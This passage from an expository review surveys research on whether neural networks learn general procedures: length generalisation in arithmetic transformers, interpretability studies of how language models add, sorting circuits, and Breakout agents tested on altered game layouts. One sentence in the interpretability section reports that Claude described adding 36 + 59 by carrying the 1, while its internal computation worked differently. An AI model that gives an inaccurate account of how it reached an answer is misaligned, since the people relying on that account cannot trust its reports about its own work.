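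But training every position is not enough. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) filled the network's input with several sums at once and shifted them at random, so that every position was trained. On ordinary addition, their networks still did no better than chance when the test examples were five or more tokens longer than those in training. The networks had evidently not learned to work out which positions correspond in a longer sum.

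The wrong answers support this explanation. When Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained networks on ten-digit numbers and tested them on eleven-digit ones, the networks often added the digits next to the ones they should have added. Much larger commercial models made the same kind of mistake in the Google study.

### Reversed digits, place labels and repeated layers

One remedy is to have the network write the answer's units digit first, so that 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 49 = 207. Each new digit then depends only on two digits of the question and a carry that the network can work out from what it has just written. The network no longer has to compute carries before it starts writing.

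Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested networks that wrote the answer units first and networks that wrote it in the usual order, using letters to mark the columns. The test sums had fifty-digit numbers and the longest possible chain of carries, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. Most of the units-first networks got these sums right once they had trained on numbers of more than forty digits. The networks that used the usual order failed, although they could add longer numbers when the digits were random and the chains short. They also got the hard sums right when the training examples included many long chains of carries.

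A model still has to locate the digits when they are reversed. In the 2021 study, a model with 220 million parameters, trained on numbers of up to fifty digits, got 86.2 per cent of sixty-digit additions right with the digits in the usual order and none right with them reversed.

Marking each digit's place with a letter lets the network line up digits by matching letters instead of counting tokens. For example, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. The first letter varies between training examples, so even short sums train the network on letters it will need for long ones.

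Two groups moved these labels out of the text and into the position encoding. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, call their version Abacus Embeddings. It gives the same label to all the units, the next label to all the tens, and so on. With the units first, 147 + 291 = 438 looks like this:

```
 digits   7 4 1 + 1 9 2 = 8 3 4
 labels   1 2 3 0 1 2 3 0 1 2 3
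```

During training, the labels start from a random number between 1 and 100. A three-digit sum might use 58, 59 and 60, so the network trains on high labels even though the numbers it adds are short. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same idea with a slightly different format.

The remaining remedy is to reuse layers. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so one layer cannot use a step that the previous layer has learned. A looped transformer passes its results through the same layer or layers repeatedly, which suits a procedure that repeats a step. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) varies the number of passes with the difficulty of the problem and reports better results on longer inputs than its comparison methods. McLeish and colleagues combined looping with Abacus labels and fed the original question back in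 at each pass.

| Method | Longest numbers in training | Longest test numbers | Accuracy beyond training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed digits, letters and randomised positions (Zhou, Alon and colleagues) | 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98% at 100 digits, best of ten runs |
| Abacus labels (McLeish and colleagues) | 20 digits | 100 digits | 92.9% |
| Abacus labels with reused layers (McLeish and colleagues) | 20 digits | 100 digits | 99.1% |
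| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | 30 digits | 200 digits | Above 95%, median of eight runs |

Some of these networks' limits have nothing to do with addition. McLeish and colleagues report success on numbers of up to 120 digits. A twenty-digit number whose labels start at 100 ends at 119, and its sum may need one more, so label 120 is about the highest the network trains on. Failure at 130 digits would show that the network had run out of trained labels, and the researchers say that a wider range of starting labels would let it add longer numbers.

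In Cho and colleagues' experiments, how long the numbers could get before a network failed also depended on its training examples. Networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could add 70-digit numbers, and those trained on up to 20 digits could add 135-digit numbers. The researchers kept the version of each network that did best on a separate set of 200-digit sums, so they used long sums to select the networks, though not to train them.

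### Luck in training

Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten networks on the same examples in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten were perfect at the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer numbers differed greatly. McLeish and colleagues report that it ranged from near-perfect on 100-digit numbers to zero on 90-digit numbers. In a further set of fifteen networks, the order of the examples also mattered, although some starting weights did well in almost any order.

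This is a good reason to test systems on larger cases, because no test at the trained lengths could have distinguished these ten networks. It also shows that one failed run is weak evidence of what a type of network can learn.

Two runs got almost no hundred-digit sums right. In the others, more than 90 per cent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. Overall, errors were spread fairly evenly along the number and were about as common with carries as without, which is roughly what we would expect from slips in a correct procedure. The strict view that any score below 100 per cent proves the rule is missing would therefore group the near-perfect runs with the two that got almost every sum wrong.

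Later methods seem more dependable. McLeish and colleagues averaged three runs and called their results fairly consistent, while Cho and colleagues reported the median of eight. But a median can be above 95 per cent even if three of the eight runs failed badly. Cho and colleagues also found that six-layer networks did slightly worse than shallower ones, and suspect that larger networks more easily learn shortcuts that work only at the lengths used in training.

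### A short program in the network's own terms

Some tasks, such as counting, never needed these remedies. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained networks to count from one number to another, as in "2 3 4 5", on sequences of up to fifty numbers. The networks then counted almost perfectly through sequences of a hundred. To explain the difference from addition, the researchers used RASP, a programming language whose instructions each correspond to something a transformer can do. Their version, RASP-L, allows no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it can't do arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

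They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer, with the same weights throughout, can do the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes how.
3. The training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Counting meets all three conditions. A program for it finds the two numbers in the question, stops if the last number written is the end point, and otherwise writes the next number. Ordinary addition fails the second condition, because lining up the digits requires arithmetic on their positions. Labelling the digits with letters and reversing their order makes a short program for addition possible.

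Whether a network can copy strings longer than those it was trained on can depend on whether the symbols repeat. If every symbol in a string is different, the network can find the symbol it has just written and copy the one after it. Networks trained on such strings of up to forty symbols copied strings of fifty perfectly. If the string contains only a's and b's, that method fails because each symbol occurs many times, and the networks failed to copy longer strings. A person copying by hand would hardly notice the difference, so a task that is simple for people need not be simple for a transformer.

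The conjecture also suggests that written-out steps help because they let the network spread a loop over many tokens, one round at a time. The researchers asked networks whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. Without written steps, the networks did not generalise to longer strings. When they wrote a running "odd" or "even" mark after each 1, most runs were perfect on strings of 50 digits after training on more than 35 digits. Written steps can also make results worse. Networks could already find the most common symbol in strings longer than those they had trained on, but their accuracy fell when the researchers chose steps that needed a more complicated program than the task itself.

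*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether having a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large network with random weights starts by mixing many computations together. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues offer the conjecture as a way to predict success, and don't claim that the trained weights carry out the program. The conjecture is also hard to refute by pointing to success on a task with no known short program, since one may still exist.

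### Learning from individual steps

The networks that succeed on the longest sums learn from the steps of a calculation and are not transformers. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network that looks at one square of a grid at a time, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring square or stays put. It learned from records of a hand-written program doing sums. The records showed what the program read and wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state.

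After the network had trained on 225 decimal sums of at most three digits, the researchers found no errors when it added numbers of up to 2,450 digits, the length at which their computer ran out of memory. At a given length, they tested ten random pairs and all hundred pairs of numbers that repeat one digit, such as 777 and 444. They included the repeated-digit pairs because an earlier network, the Neural GPU, had correctly added random binary numbers of 2,000 digits but failed on some short, regular ones. The Neural GPU learned from answers alone, and only a few random seeds gave good results.

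Papazov and colleagues point out that no general method can determine whether two such programs always agree, so their tests can't prove the network will never fail. They also gave the network exactly as many internal dimensions as the teaching program had states.

Wei's binary adder, which reached a million digits, uses a row of cells. Each cell repeatedly updates itself from its neighbours using the same learned rule, which has only 99 adjustable numbers, until no cell changes. A random million-digit sum took 22 rounds because its carries were short. Adding 1 to a number made up of a million 1s took 1,000,001 rounds because the carry had to cross the whole number. The network can therefore do more work on a harder sum, which a transformer answering in one pass cannot. But Wei trained it on the correct result of every step, taken from the known rule.

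*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) applies the method to multiplication. The digits of two binary numbers label the rows and columns of a grid, and a cell holds a 1 when its row and column are both labelled 1. A learned rule then moves the values diagonally into one column and handles the carries. After training on numbers of two to six binary digits, the network made no mistakes on random pairs of numbers up to 4,096 binary digits long, with fifty pairs tested at each of the larger sizes. Training succeeded with all ten random seeds.

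Five other networks, three of them transformers, trained on the same grids and learned to predict a single step perfectly at the training sizes. All five failed completely on longer numbers, so the step they had learned did not stay the same at every size. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on others, because attention spreads differently over a larger grid.

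### Several faults behind one failure

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums include all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, yet the network failed on three-digit numbers. Shintani then looked for the causes one at a time.

The network got 92 per cent of sums right in the form 49+07=056, but only 0.08 per cent when the same sums had an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056, so larger numbers did not cause this failure. Simplifying the place labels did not fix it. Adding the longer form to the training examples raised accuracy on that form to 44 per cent, but the network still failed on real three-digit sums.

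The next fault was in the hundreds. No sum in the original training exceeded 198, so the hundreds digit of the answer was always 0 or 1 and showed only whether the tens had carried. The network continued to treat it that way, and for 241 + 320 it would tend to put 0 in the hundreds place. This rule is incomplete but fits every training example, like copying three digits and writing 0. Examples aimed at this fault corrected it in many cases, while repeating the same amount of old material did not.

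The network could now often get the first two digits of the answer right, but it usually got the last two wrong. Training it on examples that taught the last two digits together with the correct first two raised accuracy to between 54 and 70 per cent, depending on the carries. In a slightly larger network, most of the errors left after this training were in the tens digit alone. Targeting those errors raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66 to 82 per cent, averaged over ten runs.

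The later scores come after training aimed at each fault, so they don't measure how well the network generalises by itself. The network is also far smaller than any practical language model, and larger networks may fail in other ways. But someone who saw only the original failure could have concluded that the network was unable to carry, when its first problem was an extra zero.

### Whether the format supplies the rule

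A critic might credit these successes to the designers, who showed the network where to start by reversing the digits and which digits to add by labelling them. Cho and colleagues themselves describe injecting the structure of the task into the transformer. Wei's multiplication grid provides even more help, since it already contains the product of every pair of digits, which is the first stage of long multiplication. The criticism applies most strongly to Wei's networks, which learned to reproduce steps that had been worked out using a known rule. Wei leaves the discovery of unknown rules to future work.

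This objection is weaker when applied to the labels. A network with Abacus labels or position coupling still has to learn the single-digit sums and the carry from finished answers. If the labels contained the whole rule, Cho and colleagues' networks should have handled sums as long after training on ten digits as after training on thirty, but they didn't. Results also differ between runs in the same format, which shows that the network still has something to learn.

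Defenders can also say that people don't work out column addition by themselves. Teachers tell pupils to write units under units and start from the right, and McLeish and colleagues cite this practice as a reason for their labels. A pupil taught this way still counts as having learned to add. That seems a good reply to the complaint that the network had help in training.

The network still gets help after training, though, because a program assigns the Abacus labels to every new sum. A pupil who has learned column addition can line up two numbers of any length without the teacher, but the network is more like a pupil who always receives the numbers already set out in columns. That pupil knows how to add the columns and carry, which is most of the rule, but hasn't shown that they can set out a sum themselves.

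A fairer test would give the network two unlabeled numbers, longer than any in its training, and require it to produce the labels itself. This could be difficult, judging by the model that jumped from 10e38 to 10e27. That model received place markers in the question but had to write the ones in its answer.

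## What do a network's inner workings show about the procedure it learned?

Two networks can give the same answer to every short sum but use different methods, only one of which works on long sums. Anyone with a copy of a network can record every number it computes while producing an answer, which nobody can do with a pupil. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use these records to work out how a network gets its answers and sometimes to explain where it fails.

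### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a set of components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a transformer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, while each neuron responds to some pattern in a token's list of numbers and adjusts the list accordingly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the circuit that Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, uses for arithmetic:

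1. They gave the model an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and recorded what each component produced.
2. They gave it 226 − 68, but replaced one component's output with the recorded one.
3. They measured how much less likely the model became to answer 158, and how much more likely to answer 38.

In activation patching, researchers replace a component's output and measure how much difference this makes. If the difference is large, the component matters to the calculation. To check the circuit as a whole, the team replaced the output of everything outside it with that output's average over many problems. The circuit retained 96 per cent of the model's performance. They tested only problems that the model normally gets right, so the figure provides little information about its mistakes.

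To learn what a network's components compute, and not just which ones matter, researchers propose a description and test its predictions by altering the components. If a neuron helps only with answers between 150 and 180, switching it off should reduce accuracy on problems with those answers and leave accuracy on other problems unchanged.

Many studies use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some fact, such as a number's last digit, from the network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it or even learned it. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026), probes could read simple facts about a number's last digits perfectly from a network with random weights, because those digits were in the input. An experiment that alters the network and changes its answer as predicted is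 therefore better evidence that the network uses the information.

### Adding by rotation

Modular addition works like a clock, on which 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, where 55 + 71 is 126 − 113 = 13. The networks soon got all their training examples right but did badly on other pairs. After a long plateau, their accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

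When the researchers examined the trained network, they found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles. One step on a clock with 113 numbers is 360 ÷ 113, or about 3.19 degrees. The number 55 is then at 175.2 degrees and 71 at 226.2 degrees, which add up to 401.4 degrees. Taking away a full turn leaves 41.4 degrees, which is the angle for 13. The network stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

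cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

On this dial, 13 and 14 are so close together that a little noise could make the network mix them up. The network therefore uses several dials that turn at different speeds, and only the correct answer fits all of them. On a dial with steps 40 times larger, for example, 13 and 14 would be 127 degrees apart, but 13 would be right next to 78.

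The researchers also used this explanation to follow the method as it formed. At each stage of training, they measured the network's errors after removing the rotations that the method uses, and again after removing everything else. Both measures changed steadily before accuracy on new pairs jumped. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers had been interfering with the general method, and the jump came as training removed them.

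Late in the plateau, the network already contained much of a general method but could not yet use it properly, so it still failed on new pairs. Someone who saw only those failures could not have told it apart from a network that had only memorised its examples.

Training seems to favour the general method because it penalises large weights, and a stored table needs larger weights as the number of examples grows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that this explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too few examples.

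*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a shift from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". That seems fair for pairs left out of the training data, but the whole task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. The network learns a separate representation for each number from 0 to 112 and has none for 113, so the experiment can't show whether it would handle larger numbers.

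### When the delay disappears

Gomezjurado Gonzalez studied what determines the length of the delay between fitting the training examples and handling new numbers. Each network read the digits of a whole number *n* and wrote the digits of *n*/2 if *n* was even, or 3*n* + 1 if it was odd. Every network fitted its training examples early. Networks trained on enough different numbers also handled new numbers at about the same time, and the long delay occurred only in networks trained on too few different numbers.

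Networks needed about 400 numbers to reach 90 per cent accuracy in base 6, but about 6,000 in base 8. The difference comes from the carries, not from longer numbers, since numbers have more digits in base 6 than in base 8. Multiplying the digit 5 by 3 and adding a carry of 0, 1 or 2 gives 15, 16 or 17. In base 6, all three produce a carry of 2. In base 8, 15 produces a carry of 1, while 16 and 17 produce a carry of 2, so the next digit can depend on a chain of earlier carries. A model that looks only one column ahead in decimal addition has the same problem when a column adds up to 9.

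Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases without such chains would need fewer examples. The prediction held. When 5*n* + 1 replaced 3*n* + 1, base 6 lost its advantage and bases divisible by 5 became the easy ones. Just below the threshold in base 8, accuracy on odd numbers was lower when chains were longer.

With 2,000 training numbers, networks got about 49 per cent of new cases right in base 8 and over 99 per cent in base 6. The base 8 networks only needed more examples, but an observer might have concluded from these scores that they could not learn the rule and that the base 6 networks had. The test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers, so these results don't show how the networks would do on longer numbers.

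Gomezjurado Gonzalez also tested for partial learning in networks made of an encoder, which read the number, and a decoder, which wrote the answer. He froze an encoder after long training on only 1,000 numbers and trained a new decoder on top of it, again with 1,000 numbers. This combination reached 96 per cent accuracy on new cases, compared with 27 per cent for a decoder on a random encoder and 37 per cent for a whole network trained from scratch. In a smaller test on one network, the encoder became more useful as training went on, and it kept improving after the network had begun to handle new numbers. The network had therefore been learning reusable parts of the calculation over a long period, although its test accuracy rose much more abruptly.

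### How language models add short numbers

Language models learn from general text instead of a complete set of sums, and their circuits look less orderly. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers of Llama 3 8B were enough for most of its arithmetic. They matched 91 per cent of these neurons to simple patterns, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer is between 150 and 180". The neurons produce the answer jointly. For 226 − 68, one group might make answers from 150 to 180 more likely, and another might do the same for answers ending in 8. Since 158, 168 and 178 fit both patterns, other groups would have to make 158 more likely than the other two.

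Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, meaning a collection of rough rules, and distinguish it from both an algorithm and a table of memorised answers. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems matching that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and usually reduced accuracy less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but together those neurons supported the right answer slightly less, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of heuristics.

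Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to the clock method. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two older open models, and Llama 3.1 8B as the models added numbers from 0 to 99. Each model represented numbers on a kind of helix, or corkscrew. The distance along the helix increases with the size of the number, while the position around it repeats in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 36 + 59, the cycles work like this:

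| Cycle length | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The researchers replaced GPT-J's representation of a number with a helix described by only nine quantities. This was about 86 per cent as effective at restoring the right answer as using the model's full representation. They also found that attention heads copied the two numbers to the last token, middle layers built the helix for the sum, and later layers turned it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, though they suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities.

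GPT-J got only 80.5 per cent of these sums right, so an orderly method does not guarantee reliable answers. Its representation of numbers also changed abruptly at 100, which suggests that what it learned about two-digit numbers may not carry over to three-digit ones.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found evidence that language models represent numbers digit by digit. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of errors affected only one digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, Llama 3 8B was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. We would expect the closer answers to be more likely if the model stored a number as a single quantity. Probes that treated each decimal digit as a position on a circle recovered every digit of about nine numbers in ten, in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Probes for most other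 bases recovered fewer than two in ten.

The warning about probes on untrained networks applies less to Llama here, because it receives any number below 1,000 as a single token. Without training, it would represent 375 and 376 by unrelated sets of random values, and a probe could not work on numbers outside its own training data. Levy and Geva also altered the representation. For example, they turned the tens digit of 375 halfway around its circle, which should have made the model treat the number as 325. Such changes had exactly the intended effect only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for a method that treated the number as a point on a line. So the model does use the digits, but it probably stores the number in other ways too.

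Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports how its model Claude added 36 + 59 without writing out steps. One path through the network estimated the total, while another worked out the last digit exactly. If the estimate places the total between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the 1.

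Like Zhang, Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain a procedure separately from learning to carry it out. The company also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and may introduce artefacts. Examining a prompt of a few dozen words took hours, so analysing how a model reasons through a thousand-digit sum would take far more work.

### Why the accounts disagree

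Nikankin and colleagues deny that language models use a robust algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use one for addition. The choice of models can't explain much of this disagreement, because both teams studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and closely related versions of Llama.

The tasks differ more. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic arithmetic operations on numbers of up to three digits. They found that nearly half of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation, so a method for adding two-digit numbers would not explain how a model divides.

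Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers describe what they find. Someone who sorts neurons one by one would call a neuron that responds to even numbers a heuristic, but that neuron also follows a cycle of length 2. Many such neurons could together add positions on a helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use these cycles but think they are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock method may be one of several, and their evidence for it is weaker in Llama than in the other two models. Researchers could test the clock account by rotating only the cycle of length 10 by a chosen amount. If the account is right, the answer's last digit should change by the predicted amount, whichever heuristics the sum matches.

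The helix and digit accounts are also hard to separate using existing experiments. In Levy and Geva's test, changing 375 to 325 is half a turn both for the tens digit and on a cycle of length 100. The accounts differ more on the step from 39 to 40, which is a tenth of a turn for the tens digit but only a hundredth of a turn on the longer cycle.

Models can also learn different methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model with one token per digit must first assemble its numbers, so it can't use quite the same method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that even one-layer transformers trained on modular addition don't all learn the clock method. Some use a different one that its discoverers named "Pizza".

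### Two ways to sort a list

Different procedures matter most to the uniformity argument when they give the same answers in training but different answers on larger cases. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found such a pair in small transformers trained to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The rule for sorting covers lists of any length: write the smallest number, then keep writing the next larger one until none are left.

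Each network had two layers with one attention head each, although one layer is enough for the task. The networks saw the same examples in the same order but started from different random weights. Every network compared learned to sort random lists of 16 numbers perfectly.

The researchers then removed the second layer's attention. Almost every network either still sorted perfectly or got nearly every list wrong. Those that still sorted perfectly, called single-stage networks, failed on lists much longer than 16 items. The two-stage networks, which needed both layers, sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

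The difference comes from the spacing of the numbers. If a list contains *K* different numbers from 1 to *N*, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is:

average gap = (*N* + 1) ÷ (*K* + 1)

To find the next number, a single-stage network spreads its attention over several nearby candidates, and the rest of the network appears to choose among them. The network does worse when the candidates are close together, as they are in longer lists. With numbers from 1 to 256, the average gap between one number and the next is about 15 in a list of 16 and about 2 in a list of 128. In a list of all 256 numbers, every gap is 1.

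These networks therefore also failed on some lists of the length they had trained on. They couldn't sort a shuffled list of 16 consecutive numbers, such as 40 to 55, but the numbers in a random list are almost never so closely spaced. These errors are systematic, so slips can't explain them. Failure on longer lists was correct evidence of a faulty procedure, but the fault was in handling closely spaced numbers rather than length.

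In the two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles small gaps, and the second becomes more important as the gaps grow. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing each layer to attend to a number of their choice. Redirecting the second layer nearly always changed the network's output to that number, while redirecting the first layer's direct contribution had less effect as the gaps grew. The first layer also seems to give the second an upper limit for its search. At typical gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct next number about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the first.

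Small changes to the starting weights determined which procedure a network learned. In one set of experiments, 26 per cent of networks learned a two-stage procedure when both layers started with weights of the same typical size. Making the second layer's starting weights 30 per cent larger raised this to 100 per cent, while making the first layer's 20 per cent larger reduced it to zero. In earlier experiments on addition, networks trained on identical examples could differ greatly in their performance on long numbers, plausibly because they too had learned different procedures.

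Whether using both layers helps depends on the task and on the design of the network. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks did better on long lists. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads in the sorting task, every network was single-stage, and all of them sorted longer lists.

Even the two-stage networks had not learned the complete rule. Every network failed abruptly when the gap to the next number was too wide, although the two-stage ones usually handled wider gaps. A network can therefore sort lists many times longer than those in training and still fail on a short list with one unusually wide gap.

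### Should an unfamiliar method count?

People can add correctly by more than one method, so it seems fair to say that a network that adds by rotating angles has learned modular addition for its modulus, even though no pupil would do it that way. The network can't explain why the rotations work, but that doesn't seem to disqualify it, since many children who carry correctly can't explain carrying either.

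An unfamiliar method may still have a limited range, and its details can show where the limit lies. Combining a rough total with an exact last digit works only if the estimate narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers. The estimate must therefore be within about 5 of the total, whether that total is at most 198, as with two-digit numbers, or up to 20 billion, as with ten-digit numbers. Used on whole numbers, the method needs a proportionally more precise estimate as the numbers grow, so we should expect it to fail on long ones. Such a failure would show that this method does not extend to long numbers, but it would not show that the model has no other method.

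A bag of heuristics that covers numbers of up to three digits is limited in the same way as the row of fifteen column adders, because neither has an instruction to continue. But a model that writes out its work one column at a time could get 6 + 9 from a table, a rotation or several overlapping heuristics, and still follow the general rule for the rest of the procedure.

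## What did Breakout agents get wrong when the paddle was moved?

A method for adding or sorting may show its limits only when the input gets longer or has unusual gaps, but moving one object a few pixels can be enough to show the limits of a game-playing agent. Breakout became the usual example because of DQN, an agent from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes how DQN learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. DQN's network estimated how many points would follow each possible move, and the agent usually chose the move with the highest estimate.

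According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of the 49 games and sometimes found "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the brick wall so that the ball could bounce around behind the bricks and knock them out. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, quotes a widely circulated video that goes further, saying that after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" that tunnelling is the most effective technique.

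Anyone watching the agent play can see that it opens a tunnel at one end of the wall. It is harder to tell whether the agent knows what the tunnel is for. If it did, it would presumably use a tunnel anywhere in the wall, and would still try to make one if the paddle were a little higher. Watching it play the original game can't settle this, because the layout is always the same.

### Five changes to the game

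Kansky and colleagues changed the layout, but they tested A3C, a newer DeepMind method, instead of DQN. In A3C, several copies of an agent play at once and share what they learn. The network gives a probability for each move and estimates the score to come. Training makes a move more likely in similar situations if it brings more reward than estimated, and less likely if it brings less.

Besides raising the paddle, the researchers made four other versions of the game:

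- **Middle wall.** A wall in the middle of the screen forces the player to aim around it.
- **Random target.** A single group of bricks disappears when the ball hits any of them, then reappears somewhere else.
- **Juggling.** There are no bricks, and the player has to keep three balls in play.
- **Half negative bricks.** Bricks of six colours earn a point and bricks of two colours lose one. In training, the bad bricks are scattered at random. In the test, they fill one half of the wall.

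For the first four tests, counting the raised paddle, the agents had trained only on ordinary Breakout. The average scores per game, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

| Version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | Not given | Not given | 36.33 (6.17) |
| Raised paddle | 0.60 (20.05) | 11.10 (17.44) | 41.42 (6.29) |
| Middle wall | 9.55 (17.44) | 8.00 (14.61) | 35.22 (12.23) |
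| Random target | 6.83 (5.02) | 6.88 (6.19) | 21.38 (5.02) |
| Juggling | −39.35 (14.57) | −17.52 (17.39) | −0.11 (0.34) |
| Half negative bricks | −3.80 (7.55) | 1.55 (6.41) | 5.77 (4.30) |

A3C did worse than Schema Networks, Vicarious' own system, in every version. But its average of 0.60 with the raised paddle doesn't mean that it scored about zero every time. A standard deviation of 20 means that the scores were widely spread, so the agent may have played some games quite well and others very badly. (Two of the standard deviations, 17.44 and 5.02, each occur twice in the results, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

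Schema Networks scored slightly higher with the raised paddle than with the ordinary one, though the difference is smaller than the standard deviations. The ball comes back sooner when the paddle is higher, so the player may have had time to hit more bricks in the 2,500 frames allowed for each game. Raising the paddle doesn't seem to make the game harder for a player who can adapt to it.

### Learning rules about objects

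A Schema Network learns what causes what in the game and uses that knowledge to plan, rather than learning which move to make in response to each pattern on the screen. Its input is a list of objects and their properties instead of raw pixels. Each rule it learns, called a schema, predicts one property of one object in the next frame. For example, one schema might predict that the paddle will move left if the player chooses "left" and the space on that side is empty. Another might predict that the ball will change direction when it is next to a brick.

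A schema makes its prediction only if all its conditions hold. When several schemas predict the same thing, one of them is enough. If no schema predicts a change, the object stays where it is:

object at a position next = (any schema predicts it there) OR (it is there now AND no schema moves it)

To learn schemas, the program searches its record of past frames for a set of conditions that predicts some of the changes that happened and none that didn't. It removes any conditions it doesn't need, then looks for another schema to cover the changes that are still unexplained. It stops when it reaches a preset number of schemas.

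To choose its moves, the program first works forwards from the current frame to find rewards that may be within reach. It then works backwards from the nearest one to find moves that would lead to it. If there are none, it tries the next reward. It also tries to avoid as many losses as it can along the way.

This design explains why the raised paddle caused so little trouble. A schema's conditions refer to an object and its neighbours, not to places on the screen, and the program applies the same schema everywhere. If the ball bounces when it touches the paddle in one row, the schema predicts the same bounce five rows higher. Similarly, a column adder that uses the same rule in every column needs no new rule for longer numbers.

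The researchers therefore built part of the answer into Schema Networks, which started with the assumption that the same causes have the same effects everywhere on the screen. The system still had to learn from experience that paddles make balls bounce. The labels that helped small transformers line up digits raised a similar question about how much of the rule the designers had supplied, but those labels only marked which digits belonged together.

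### How fair was the comparison?

The researchers didn't measure A3C's score on the standard game, so they can't say how far it fell when they raised the paddle. This is the most important gap in the results. The score probably fell a long way, since Vicarious described the same agent as achieving "expert scores" on the original game, but a company's description of a rival method is weaker evidence than a measured score.

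Vicarious did give scores on the original game in a similar test on Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at rows of aliens and shelters behind bunkers. When the bunkers were 3 per cent higher, A3C's average score fell from 44.2 to 34.5 out of a possible 50, and Schema Networks' fell from 46.5 to 45.4. A3C lost about a fifth of its score, a real drop but far from a collapse. The effect of a small change in layout evidently depends on the game and on what moves.

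Vicarious's A3C agent may also have had too little practice, since it trained on only 200,000 frames of Breakout. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (Gamrian and Goldberg, 2018) trained an A3C agent on the Atari version for 43 million frames, more than 200 times as many, to reach a score of 302. Vicarious wrote its own version of the game, which may have been quicker to learn, so the frame counts don't show that its agent was undertrained. But an agent that has only just learned to play may have a more fragile policy than one with long practice.

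The A3C scores average the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Networks scores average all five. This choice favoured A3C, so it can't explain why A3C lost. But each A3C score depends on only two trained agents, and networks that start from different random weights can differ greatly in how they handle new cases, as the experiments on addition showed.

Schema Networks had a harder test in one respect, because they trained on half as many frames and on a smaller board, called Mini Breakout, before playing on the standard board. Their score of 36.33 therefore measures how well they handled a change in size as well as layout, although Kansky and colleagues don't give the dimensions of either board. Vicarious also trained a Schema Network on small puzzles from Sokoban, a game about pushing blocks onto targets, and showed it solving larger ones. The company gave examples but no success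 rate.

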